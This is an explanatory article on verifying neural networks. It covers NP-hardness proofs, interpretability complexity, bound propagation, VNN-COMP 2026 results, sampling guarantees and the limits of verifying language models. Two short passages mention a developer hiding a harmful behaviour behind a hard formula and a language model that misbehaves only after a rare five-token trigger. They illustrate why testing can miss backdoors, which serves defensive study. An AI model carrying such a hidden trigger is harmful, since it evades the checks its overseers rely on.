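Exhaustive checking is possible for a network of any depth if the set of inputs is small. For example, addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. A network that adds two numbers this way has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, and a computer can run a small network on all of them in moments. A network with a thousand layers would take longer per input, but the number of inputs would be the same.

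Checking every input doesn't explain how a network gets its answers. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that add modulo 59. Earlier researchers had found that these models represent the numbers a and b as waves, and that the feed-forward sublayer doubles the waves' frequency. They knew about the doubling only from running the sublayer on every input. Yip and colleagues argue that such a check provides "zero understanding" of how the sublayer works inside.

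They then found an explanation. Each hidden unit in the sublayer contributes the area of one thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π, k is a frequency and c is a possible answer. The cosine on the right is largest when c equals a + b, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

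The explanation also reduces the computation needed for checking. Running the sublayer on n inputs requires going through its weights n times. With the integral, Yip and colleagues could put an upper limit on the sublayer's error by going through the weights about once, plus one simple step per input. They use this saving to measure how much they have understood. However, their guarantee is weaker than a full check, because they aimed only to show that the error is smaller than the integral.

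### Why researchers expect no fast method

There is strong reason to think that no method can check every ReLU network quickly, not even a cleverer one that avoids listing cases.

One counterexample is enough to prove that the answer to "Does any input in this set break the requirement?" is yes, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions like this one, where a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can confirm quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Finding the proof may take far longer than confirming it.

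Sälzer and Lange (2021) point out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that a counterexample consists of real numbers, which might have too many digits to write down. An expanded version of their paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), supplies a limit on their length, which earlier work had left out.

A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it without growing too much. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would therefore give fast methods for all of NP, including many problems in scheduling, route planning and logic. Nobody has found one in more than fifty years. Most computer scientists believe none exists, but nobody has proved this.

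Katz and colleagues showed that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete. All known methods that always give a correct answer can therefore take exponential time on some networks. Although a counterexample is short, a proof that a network has none may have to be very long.

### A logical formula in one hidden layer

The usual way to prove this hardness is to turn a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses of three terms each, for example

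(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃).

The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. Here, for example, setting x₁ to true and the other two to false works. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ choices, and no known method is fast for every formula.

A set of test problems in the 2026 verification competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, encodes such formulas as ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Each clause gets one hidden unit, which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For the example above:

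h₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1)
y₁ = 1 − h₁ − h₂

The output y₁ is 1 only if both clauses are true. The input (1, 0, 0) gives y₁ = 1. The input (1, 1, 0) makes the second clause false, so h₂ = 1 and y₁ = 0.

This is not enough, because the network accepts any numbers from 0 to 1. If every variable is ½, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause unit is 0 and y₁ is 1, whatever the formula. The rest of the network rules out such inputs. For each variable it computes

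x − ReLU(2x − 1),

which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere in between. This takes two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x − 1), and a second output y₂ adds up the results for all variables. The formula can be made true exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0.

A formula with v variables and c clauses thus becomes a network with v inputs, c + 2v hidden units and two outputs. The example needs 2 + 6 = 8 hidden units. The competition's formulas have up to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable, so the largest possible network has 700 hidden units, all in one layer.

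A verifier that was fast on every network with one hidden layer would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT formula. Sälzer and Lange likewise proved that one layer is enough for NP-hardness, even when the requirements are simple. (A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it.) Checking is easy without a hidden layer. A linear function is lowest when every input with a positive weight takes its smallest allowed value and every other input takes its largest, so one calculation finds the minimum. The problem becomes NP-complete with the first hidden layer and remains so however many more layers the network has.

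The original proof by Katz and colleagues contained a minor error. To keep inputs close to 0 or 1, they required ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to be at most ε, a small positive number. Manino and colleagues point out that every x from 0 to 1 meets this condition, so it doesn't exclude the values in between. The formula x − ReLU(2x − 1) repairs the proof, and its conclusion still holds.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) uses another version of the encoding, in which a network with two hidden layers outputs the number of true clauses. This version helps to prove that several other questions about networks are hard.

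Depth can also make checking hard when a network has only one input. With one hidden layer of n units, such a network has at most n + 1 linear pieces, and a program can check them one by one. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that checking narrow networks is NP-hard by packing all the variables into the digits of one number. In base 4, the digit 1 stands for true and 3 for false, so "true, false, true" becomes 0.131, which is 29/64. The requirement being checked covers all numbers of a given length whose base-4 digits are 1s and 3s. A narrow network can grow only by adding layers, so the hardness in this case requires depth.

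### Three questions about a single decision

A person may also want to know why a network made a particular decision. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how much computation such questions take for models whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. They chose three:

- **Minimum change required:** can flipping at most k inputs change the answer?
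- **Minimum sufficient reason:** do at most k of the input values guarantee the answer, whatever the others are?
- **Count completions:** given the values of some inputs, how many ways of filling in the rest produce the answer 1?

In the XOR network, the input (1, 1) gives 0. Flipping either input changes the output to 1, so neither input alone guarantees 0. If we know only that x₁ is 1, the output is still 1 when x₂ is 0.

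The study compared perceptrons, which have no hidden layer, with multilayer ReLU networks and free binary decision diagrams. These diagrams, which include decision trees, are like flowcharts that test one input at a time and never test the same input twice on one route.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
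| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "Is there a choice that works against every possible response?", which researchers believe are harder than those in NP. #P contains problems of counting solutions, and researchers believe its hardest problems are harder still.

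The minimum change that alters a perceptron's answer is easy to find because each input contributes to the sum separately. Suppose the weights are 3, −5 and −2, the bias is 0 and the inputs are 1, 0 and 1. The sum is 1, and the perceptron answers 1 whenever the sum is at least 0. Flipping the first input lowers the sum by 3, flipping the second lowers it by 5, and flipping the third raises it by 2. The best single change is to flip the second input, and the best k changes are the k flips that lower the sum most.

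In a multilayer network, the effect of changing one input can depend on which others change. To prove hardness, Barceló and colleagues used a problem that amounts to placing cameras at street corners so that every street has a camera on at least one end. They built a network with one input per corner that outputs 1 when every street is covered. If all inputs start at 0, the smallest number of flips that changes the output is the smallest number of cameras needed to cover every street.

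By these results, both perceptrons and decision diagrams are easier to explain than multilayer networks. But counting completions is in the same complexity class for perceptrons, which have no hidden layers, as it is for deep networks. Barceló and colleagues did find, however, that counting is fast for perceptrons if their weights are small whole numbers, and that a fast method can approximate the count for any perceptron. Under standard assumptions, neither is true of multilayer networks.

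These complexity classes do not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Every hardness result for multilayer networks in the table already holds for a small, fixed number of layers, and adding layers does not put the problem in a harder class.

### Six layers against 36

Barceló and colleagues compared depths using parameterised complexity, which treats part of a problem, such as the number k, as small. In the camera problem, a program can find out whether k cameras are enough in about 2ᵏ steps times the size of the map, or about a billion steps for 10 cameras and a map of size one million.

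Another NP-complete problem is to decide whether a social network contains k people who all know each other. With a million people and k = 10, there are about 10⁵³ groups to try. Faster methods exist, but researchers believe that the running time of any method must include the network's size raised to a power that grows with k. So two NP-complete problems can differ greatly in difficulty when k is small.

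Barceló and colleagues applied this approach to the minimum-change question, with k as the number of flips. They used the classes W(Maj)[1], W(Maj)[2] and so on, which are based on circuits of majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Higher classes allow deeper circuits. They proved that, for networks with 3t + 3 layers, the question is at least as hard as every problem in W(Maj)[t] and belongs to W(Maj)[3t + 7].

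With t = 1, the question for 6-layer networks is in W(Maj)[10]. With t = 11, the question for 36-layer networks is at least as hard as every problem in W(Maj)[11]. If W(Maj)[11] contains problems that W(Maj)[10] does not, the question is strictly harder for 36 layers than for 6. These layer counts include the output layer, so the 6-layer networks have 5 hidden layers and the 36-layer networks have 35.

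The result depends on the unproved assumption that each class in the series is larger than the one before. It also requires that the number of digits in the weights and biases grow no faster than in proportion to the logarithm of the number of units. Because the proof compares whole families of networks, it does not show that 12 layers are harder to analyse than 6, and some 36-layer networks are trivial to analyse. Even so, the result is rare theoretical evidence that depth itself can make a network harder to explain.

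Barceló and colleagues analyse worst cases, and they acknowledge that other measures might better describe how hard models are to interpret in practice. They study explanations of single decisions, not of everything a model has learned, and their results vary with the question asked. They do not present computational difficulty as the definitive meaning of interpretability. Most other definitions tie it to human judgement.

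### Searching for the smallest circuit

Researchers usually prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand, but finding the smallest one can require an enormous search. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are 2¹⁴⁴ possible subsets of heads, or about 2 × 10⁴³. The number would be the same if all 144 heads were in one block.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four meanings of "minimal", using a toy network with two binary inputs and six parts. The parts compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0. The network combines all six with XOR, and since equal values cancel, its output is simply x₂. Several smaller circuits give the same output:

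| Kind of circuit | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part is necessary | Parts 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | No single part can be removed | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | No group of parts can be removed | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | Part 1 |

A circuit can look minimal when it isn't. In a circuit with parts 1, 2 and 3, removing part 2 or part 3 alone changes the output, but removing both does not, because they cancel each other.

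Federico Adolfi and colleagues introduced quasi-minimal circuits in 2025, along with a fast way to find them. Their method puts the parts in order and removes half of them. If the rest still reproduces the behaviour, it removes more, and if not, it puts some back. Each test halves the uncertain range, until the method finds a point where removing one more part breaks the circuit. For 144 heads this takes about eight tests. Finding a locally minimal circuit takes up to roughly 144², or about 20,000, because the search has to keep retesting parts. The fast method gives a much weaker guarantee, since its circuit may contain many unnecessary parts.

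Each test can also be hard. Researchers normally compare a circuit with the full network on a sample of inputs, but Hadad and colleagues require the two to agree over a continuous range of inputs. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with shared inputs, then use a verifier to prove that the two sets of outputs stay close. For ReLU networks, each such test is an instance of an NP-complete problem. The extra work can be worthwhile, because in their experiments on image networks, tiny changes to the input broke circuits that had passed tests on samples.

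### Hard cases and ordinary cases

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of a given size, and many networks may be much easier to check. According to Katz and colleagues, earlier specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Their program proved several properties of the 300-unit ACAS Xu networks, including that a network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. It did not have to check 10⁹⁰ patterns, because it could ignore many of the ReLUs.

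In the XOR network, for example, if both inputs lie between 0 and 0.4, their sum is at most 0.8, so h₂ is always off and only one activation pattern needs checking. If similar reasoning showed that 280 of 300 units were each always on or always off, at most 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns would remain. Repeated structure can also help, as it did with the sawtooth network.

Logic problems behave in a similar way. Random 3-SAT formulas tend to be hardest at about 4.3 clauses per variable. With far fewer clauses, a solution is usually easy to find, and with far more, a contradiction usually appears early, even though 3-SAT is NP-complete.

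Small random changes to the weights destroy most of the pieces of the sawtooth network, but *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that they do not remove the hardness of checking. It starts from the NP-hard problem of distinguishing formulas whose clauses can all be true at once from formulas in which at least a tenth of the clauses are false whatever values the variables take. The gap between the two kinds grows with the number of clauses, which leaves room for small errors in the weights.

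Hard cases matter most when someone has a reason to create them. A developer who wanted to hide a harmful behaviour could build a difficult formula into a network, so that finding the input that triggers the behaviour would require solving the formula. An ordinary trained network contains no formula planted for this purpose, but its weights are not random either. We therefore cannot use worst-case theory to predict how long a verifier will take on such a network, and have to run one to find out.

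## What verifiers can prove in practice

Progress is easiest to see on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have about 13,000 parameters each. Their five inputs describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft. Each network scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right, and the system picks the one with the lowest score.

In 2017 Katz and colleagues checked ten requirements with their program, Reluplex. One requirement forbids the answer "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer, and Reluplex proved that 42 of the 45 networks meet it. The program extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programming. It initially allows units to have values that violate the ReLU rule, then repairs the units one at a time. It treats "on" and "off" as separate cases for a unit only if repeated repairs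 of that unit fail.

According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In their 2026 verification competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and requirement, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. The published times of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, are mostly under three seconds, on networks just as deep as those of 2017. Faster hardware accounts for some of the speedup, since Reluplex did not use a graphics processor, but the methods also changed.

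### Bounds for every unit

Most of the leading tools use bound propagation. They start from the allowed range of each input and work out a range for every unit, layer by layer, up to the output. If the whole output range meets the requirement, the tool has proved the requirement for every allowed input, however many there are.

The simplest version uses intervals. In the XOR network with inputs anywhere from 0 to 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1. If we treat these ranges as independent, the output h₁ − 2h₂ is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because the output never exceeds 1. Reaching 2 would require h₁ to be 2 while h₂ is 0, and no input produces both values.

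Linear bounds keep track of such connections. Suppose a unit's weighted sum z can be anything from l to u, where l is negative and u is positive. Then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. The ReLU's bent graph lies between these two straight lines, so the tool can keep working with linear expressions.

For h₂ in the XOR network, z = s − 1, where s is the sum of the inputs, so l = −1 and u = 1. The lower line gives

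h₁ − 2h₂ ≤ s − 2α(s − 1).

With α = 0 or α = 1, the right-hand side can reach 2. With α = ½ it is exactly 1 for every s, the best possible bound. The upper line gives h₂ ≤ s/2, so h₁ − 2h₂ is never negative. Together the two lines prove that the output stays between 0 and 1, without splitting into cases. α,β-CROWN searches for good values of α by gradient ascent, much as training searches for good weights.

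### How bounds loosen with depth

Interval bounds can get much worse as a network gets deeper. Consider a network with two units per layer, where each layer turns the values u and v into

(u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2

and then adds biases. Applying this twice gives back u and v, apart from a constant shift. Let each input vary by up to 0.001 from its central value, and choose the biases so that every unit equals 2 when the inputs are at their central values. All the ReLUs then stay on and have no effect.

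An interval calculation treats u and v as independent. If each can vary by r, then u + v can vary by 2r, and dividing by √2 leaves √2 × r. The same holds for u − v. So the interval grows by a factor of √2 at every layer:

| Layers | Largest true deviation | Deviation allowed by interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 1.024 |

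After 20 layers the interval is 1,024 times its original width, although the network only shifts its inputs. The bounds are exact for a single layer, but error enters at the next one because u + v and u − v cannot both be at their largest, and interval bounds do not include this constraint.

The bounds loosen with depth, and width determines how fast. With four units per layer, each unit can add or subtract each of the four incoming values and halve the result. Two such layers again restore the input, but the interval now doubles at every layer and grows about a million-fold over 20 layers.

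Linear bounds repair both examples completely. Instead of a range, the tool writes each unit as an expression in the units of the layer below, and substitutes backwards until only the inputs are left. Over two layers, the first unit becomes

((u + v)/√2 + (u − v)/√2)/√2 = u,

plus a constant. Its deviation is therefore 0.001 after 2, 10 or 20 layers.

Linear bounds take much more computation than interval bounds. For 20 layers of 1,000 units, one pass of interval bounds takes about 20 million multiplications for each end of the range. Linear bounds for every unit require a separate substitution from each layer back to the input, which adds up to 190 products of 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, or about 190 billion multiplications. Doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples this count, and doubling the width multiplies it by eight.

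Real networks also have units that can be either on or off, and each of these leaves a gap between its upper and lower linear bounds. Looser bounds in the early layers leave more such units in later layers, so even linear bounds loosen somewhat with depth.

Other tools, including CORA from the Technical University of Munich and the French tool PyRAT, use zonotopes. These describe each unit as a central value plus multiples of shared error terms, so errors that cancel in the network can also cancel in the bounds.

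### Splitting into cases

Even the best linear bounds may be too loose to prove an obvious fact. Suppose two hidden units both compute ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0, but the linear bounds on the two units allow any value from −½ to ½. If the verifier handles x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 separately, both units are linear in each case and the bounds become exact.

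Branch-and-bound applies this idea repeatedly. The tool calculates bounds, and if they do not settle the question, it picks an undecided unit and splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. The added condition tightens the bounds in each case. The tool drops every case it can prove and splits the rest again. For a ReLU network this always ends in principle, because after enough splits every unit is decided and the network is linear in each case. But the number of cases can double with each split, so the tool may run out of time.

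Tools can also split the range of an input, which works well when there are only a few inputs. With interval bounds alone, though, proving that the XOR network's output never exceeds 1.1 requires dividing the input region into 400 equal squares (20 by 20). Splitting on h₂ instead requires two cases and proves a tighter bound of 1.

Much of the recent progress comes from discarding cases sooner. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the α,β-CROWN team describes a way to rule out parts of a case before splitting it further. The team reports that this cut running time by more than half on one kind of control engineering problem.

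A tool called SuperSimple gives some idea of how much branch-and-bound contributes. It searches for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds, but never splits a problem into smaller ones. In the 2026 competition, it settled 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu checks, while α,β-CROWN settled all of them. SuperSimple did not use a graphics processor, which may explain part of the difference.

### The 2026 competition

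The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 checks in 24 benchmarks, up from 16 benchmarks the year before. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the checks (94%), proving 1,982 requirements and refuting 1,182.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108, and none of its answers in the main track counted as incorrect. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

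Four tools settled the checks on all 100 networks that encode logic formulas, although that type of problem is NP-complete. Of the 209 checks that α,β-CROWN did not settle, 190 came from five image-classifier benchmarks.

The largest network was VGG-16, the 16-layer image classifier from 2014. Its 18 requirements allowed changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image, which has 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 requirements. Fifteen took between 9 and 27 seconds, and the other three took about 18 minutes each. The table of running times identifies the checks only by number, so it doesn't show whether those three allowed changes to the most pixels.

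| Networks | Layers with weights | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 2 | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 7 | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 2 or 3 blocks | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 19 or 21 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 | 16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

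The success rates do not follow depth or the number of parameters. The shallow vision transformers had the lowest rates, although α,β-CROWN's developers had made them "relatively shallow and narrow" so that tools might be able to verify them. Attention is one likely reason, because it multiplies quantities that depend on the input, and such products are harder to bound than a ReLU.

Networks with few inputs are much easier to verify. Another benchmark contains networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools settled all 32 of its checks. Those networks also have a special structure with many zero weights, which helps make them easy to verify.

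### Small neighbourhoods and selected cases

Most of the image checks concern local robustness: the tool has to prove that a network gives the same answer for every image close to a chosen one. In the vision-transformer benchmark, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image may change by at most 1/255, or one brightness level. If each value can go up, go down or stay the same, there are about 3³⁰⁷², or 10¹⁴⁶⁶, possible images, far too many to test one by one.

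The network could receive about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different images, and proofs for all 10,000 test images would together cover only about one in 10⁵⁹²⁸ of them. They would not cover a new photograph, even one of the same object. Such a proof also does not show that the network's answer is right unless someone has labelled the original image.

Verifiers can produce broader proofs when a network has few inputs. Some ACAS Xu requirements cover large parts of the input space. In a benchmark of controllers with two to six inputs, verifiers check whether a safety condition holds at every point of a bounded space. Three tools settled all 12 of those checks.

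The 94% success rate also depends on which checks the organisers accepted. All the checks in a benchmark normally had to fit into six hours, and the people who proposed them often adjusted their difficulty. For CIFAR-100, they removed images that basic linear bounds could already settle, so SuperSimple proved none of the remaining requirements, although it found 33 counterexamples. For the vision transformers, they removed easy images and those for which a search found a counterexample. For an object-detection benchmark, they replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one.

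These choices make sense for comparing tools, since checks that every tool passes or every tool fails don't show which tool is better. But because of these choices, 94% is not an estimate of how often a verifier would succeed on a network that somebody wants to use. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, one of them with collaborators.

### A wider network of the same depth

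One benchmark comes close to separating width from depth. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained seven-layer convolutional networks, each in a standard and a wider version, with a method meant to make them robust and easy to verify. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Images and allowed change | Version | Correct | Correct and proven robust | Timed out |
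|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

For the two CIFAR-10 networks tested with changes of up to 2/255, verification timed out more than twice as often on the wider one, though both had the same depth. This is good evidence that a network can become harder to check without getting deeper.

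The wide network's lower score in the table, with 60% of images proven instead of 66%, probably doesn't mean it is less robust. A misclassified image needs no proof, so the timeouts should all be on correctly classified images. Subtracting the proven and timed-out images from the correctly classified ones leaves about 11% for both networks, which are the images with a counterexample. The wide network's score is therefore lower because the verifier timed out on more of its images.

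The comparison has some weaknesses. The wide network has more parameters as well as more units per layer, and the networks were trained separately, so their weights differ. The wide network also classified 183 more images correctly, which gave the verifier more to prove, but 183 images are too few to account for 775 additional timeouts.

Width made no difference at 8/255, perhaps because training for such large changes produces networks that are easy to check at any width. This training also lowers accuracy, and both versions misclassify more than 40% of unaltered images.

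The competition has no equally good test of depth. Its two CIFAR-100 networks have 17 and 19 convolutional layers, but they also differ in width.

Another benchmark shows that difficulty can come from the way a network represents a function. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more units that can be either on or off. For example, it is possible to replace x with ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which has the same value but adds two units that depend on the sign of x. The benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 of its checks, while PyRAT settled 94.

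### Errors in verifiers and in arithmetic

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it, and is usually much harder to confirm than a counterexample. The competition accepts a tool's claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 checks, with published times close to one second each. No other tool managed more than 123. ACT may have found a better method, but its perfect score needs independent confirmation. The benchmark contains hardly any cases with known counterexamples, so it would not expose a tool that reports false proofs, and ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks counted as incorrect.

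The organisers also counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. They hope eventually to require tools to write out their proofs so that a separate, simpler program can check them.

A proof based on exact arithmetic can miss rounding errors, and Manino and colleagues point to evidence that these errors are large enough to invalidate many proofs. One remedy is to verify the program code that runs the network, including its rounding. They tried eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%. The largest network had 170,000 parameters, and the verifiers could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Proofs about the code that runs are therefore much further off than proofs that assume exact arithmetic.

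### Sampling instead of proving

When a verifier can't prove a property, sampling can give a weaker guarantee. Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from the distribution the network will receive in use and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So after a million tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about three in a million.

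The formula doesn't include depth or the number of parameters, so a tester could apply it to a network with a thousand layers. But a failure rate of three in a million still allows 3,000 failures in a billion uses. The bound also no longer holds if the inputs change or if someone deliberately searches for failures. A language model might misbehave only after one particular sequence of five tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random five-token sequence has a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of matching it.

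SobolBox, one of the tools in the competition, relies mainly on sampling. It spreads test inputs evenly over the allowed range, searches for extreme outputs near the most promising inputs, and reports a proof if it finds no output that breaks the requirement. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". It settled all 32 checks on the networks with two inputs, but two of its answers about image generators counted as incorrect.

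Randomised smoothing uses sampling to guarantee local robustness. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter described the standard version in 2019. It adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the winning answer with probability at least p, where p is above ½, then no change to the image shorter than

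R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the combined answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared components. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64 on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1.

Cohen and his co-authors applied randomized smoothing to a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet and certified a correct answer for 49% of test images against every change with a Euclidean length below 0.5. A change of that size could shift all 150,528 input values by about a third of a brightness level each, or a single value by about half its range.

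The method needs only the network's answers, so extra layers only make each run slower. However, the guarantee applies to the combined answer over many noisy copies, not to a single run of the original network. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because p is an estimate. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all agree, the radius is at most about 3.8σ when the allowed chance of error is 0.1%. More noise makes the radius larger but the images harder to recognise.

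Neuron coverage, the share of units that a test set switches on, gives no comparable guarantee. Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed it in 2017. It can be used to find units that were never active in testing, but as the XOR network showed, even a perfect score does not mean that the tests were sufficient. In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found that test sets built for high coverage revealed fewer defects and contained inputs that were less natural.

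### Proofs that use an explanation

Someone who understands how a network works may be able to write a much shorter proof. Jason Gross and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers with one attention layer to find the largest number in a list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible lists (about 16.8 million), few enough for a computer to try them all.

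The transformers find the largest number in a list by attending most strongly to large numbers and copying the one that receives the most attention. A proof can therefore be built from combinations of the largest number, the last number and one competitor, using the competitor's worst possible effect, rather than from whole lists. There are about 64³, or 262,144, such combinations, and the proof gives a lower limit on the model's accuracy over all lists.

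Gross and his co-authors compared many proofs that guarantee a model's minimum accuracy. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the model and guaranteed a lower accuracy. Proofs based on more faithful explanations of the model gave stronger guarantees. This suggests a way to test explanations, because a wrong account of the mechanism cannot support a short proof with a strong guarantee.

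The main obstacle was noise in the weights, meaning small deviations with no pattern that an explanation could use. A proof has to assume that these deviations combine in the worst possible way, and the errors compound across successive weight matrices. Interval bounds loosen in much the same way, but tighter bounds fixed that example because the errors canceled in a known way. If depth adds more noisy matrices in sequence, it should make this kind of proof harder, even for a model that people understand well. The experiments used only one layer, so it is not yet known how quickly the difficulty grows in deeper models.

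Yip and colleagues' integral for addition modulo 59 supports the same kind of proof for a feed-forward sublayer, again with a weaker guarantee than a full check. Hadad and colleagues instead used a verifier to check the explanation, which is a small circuit. Their proofs show that the circuit can be trusted to describe the network over a range of inputs, but not that the network's behaviour there is desirable. The method works only on networks that the verifier can handle.

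### How far this reaches language models

The competition benchmark closest to a chatbot is safeNLP. One of its two networks detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, which matters because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. The other detects medical questions. A language model first turns the user's sentence into 30 numbers, then a network with one hidden layer of 128 units classifies them.

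For each check, the benchmark's designers produced variants of a sentence with typing errors, changed words and paraphrases. They drew the smallest box around the resulting points in the 30-dimensional space and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in it. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 checks, but the requirement held in only 418. In the other 662, the classifier gives a wrong answer at some point in the box, though possibly no real sentence corresponds to that point. Even when the requirement holds, a paraphrase that the designers did not think of may lie outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The proof also does not cover the language model that turns sentences into points.

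Manino and colleagues write that work on verifying language models is well under way, but that networks with more than a few million units remain a challenge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 72 million hidden units in its feed-forward sublayers alone. It has almost 12,000 times as many parameters as VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, but is only about 15 times as deep, counted in weight matrices.

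Depth becomes a bigger problem when a model writes a long answer, because a verifier would have to carry its bounds through every layer again for each token. A small uncertainty early on could change a token and everything after it.

Even for a much smaller or shallower model, someone would still have to state the requirement in a form a verifier can use. "The output stays between 0 and 1" works because it is a condition on numbers. For "the answer contains no dangerous advice", somebody would first have to build a program that recognises dangerous advice, and the proof would only be as good as that program.

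safeNLP's designers suggest using verified networks more modestly, as filters that screen messages before they reach a larger system. A proof could guarantee that the filter recognises every input in a stated box, but the language model behind it would still depend on testing.
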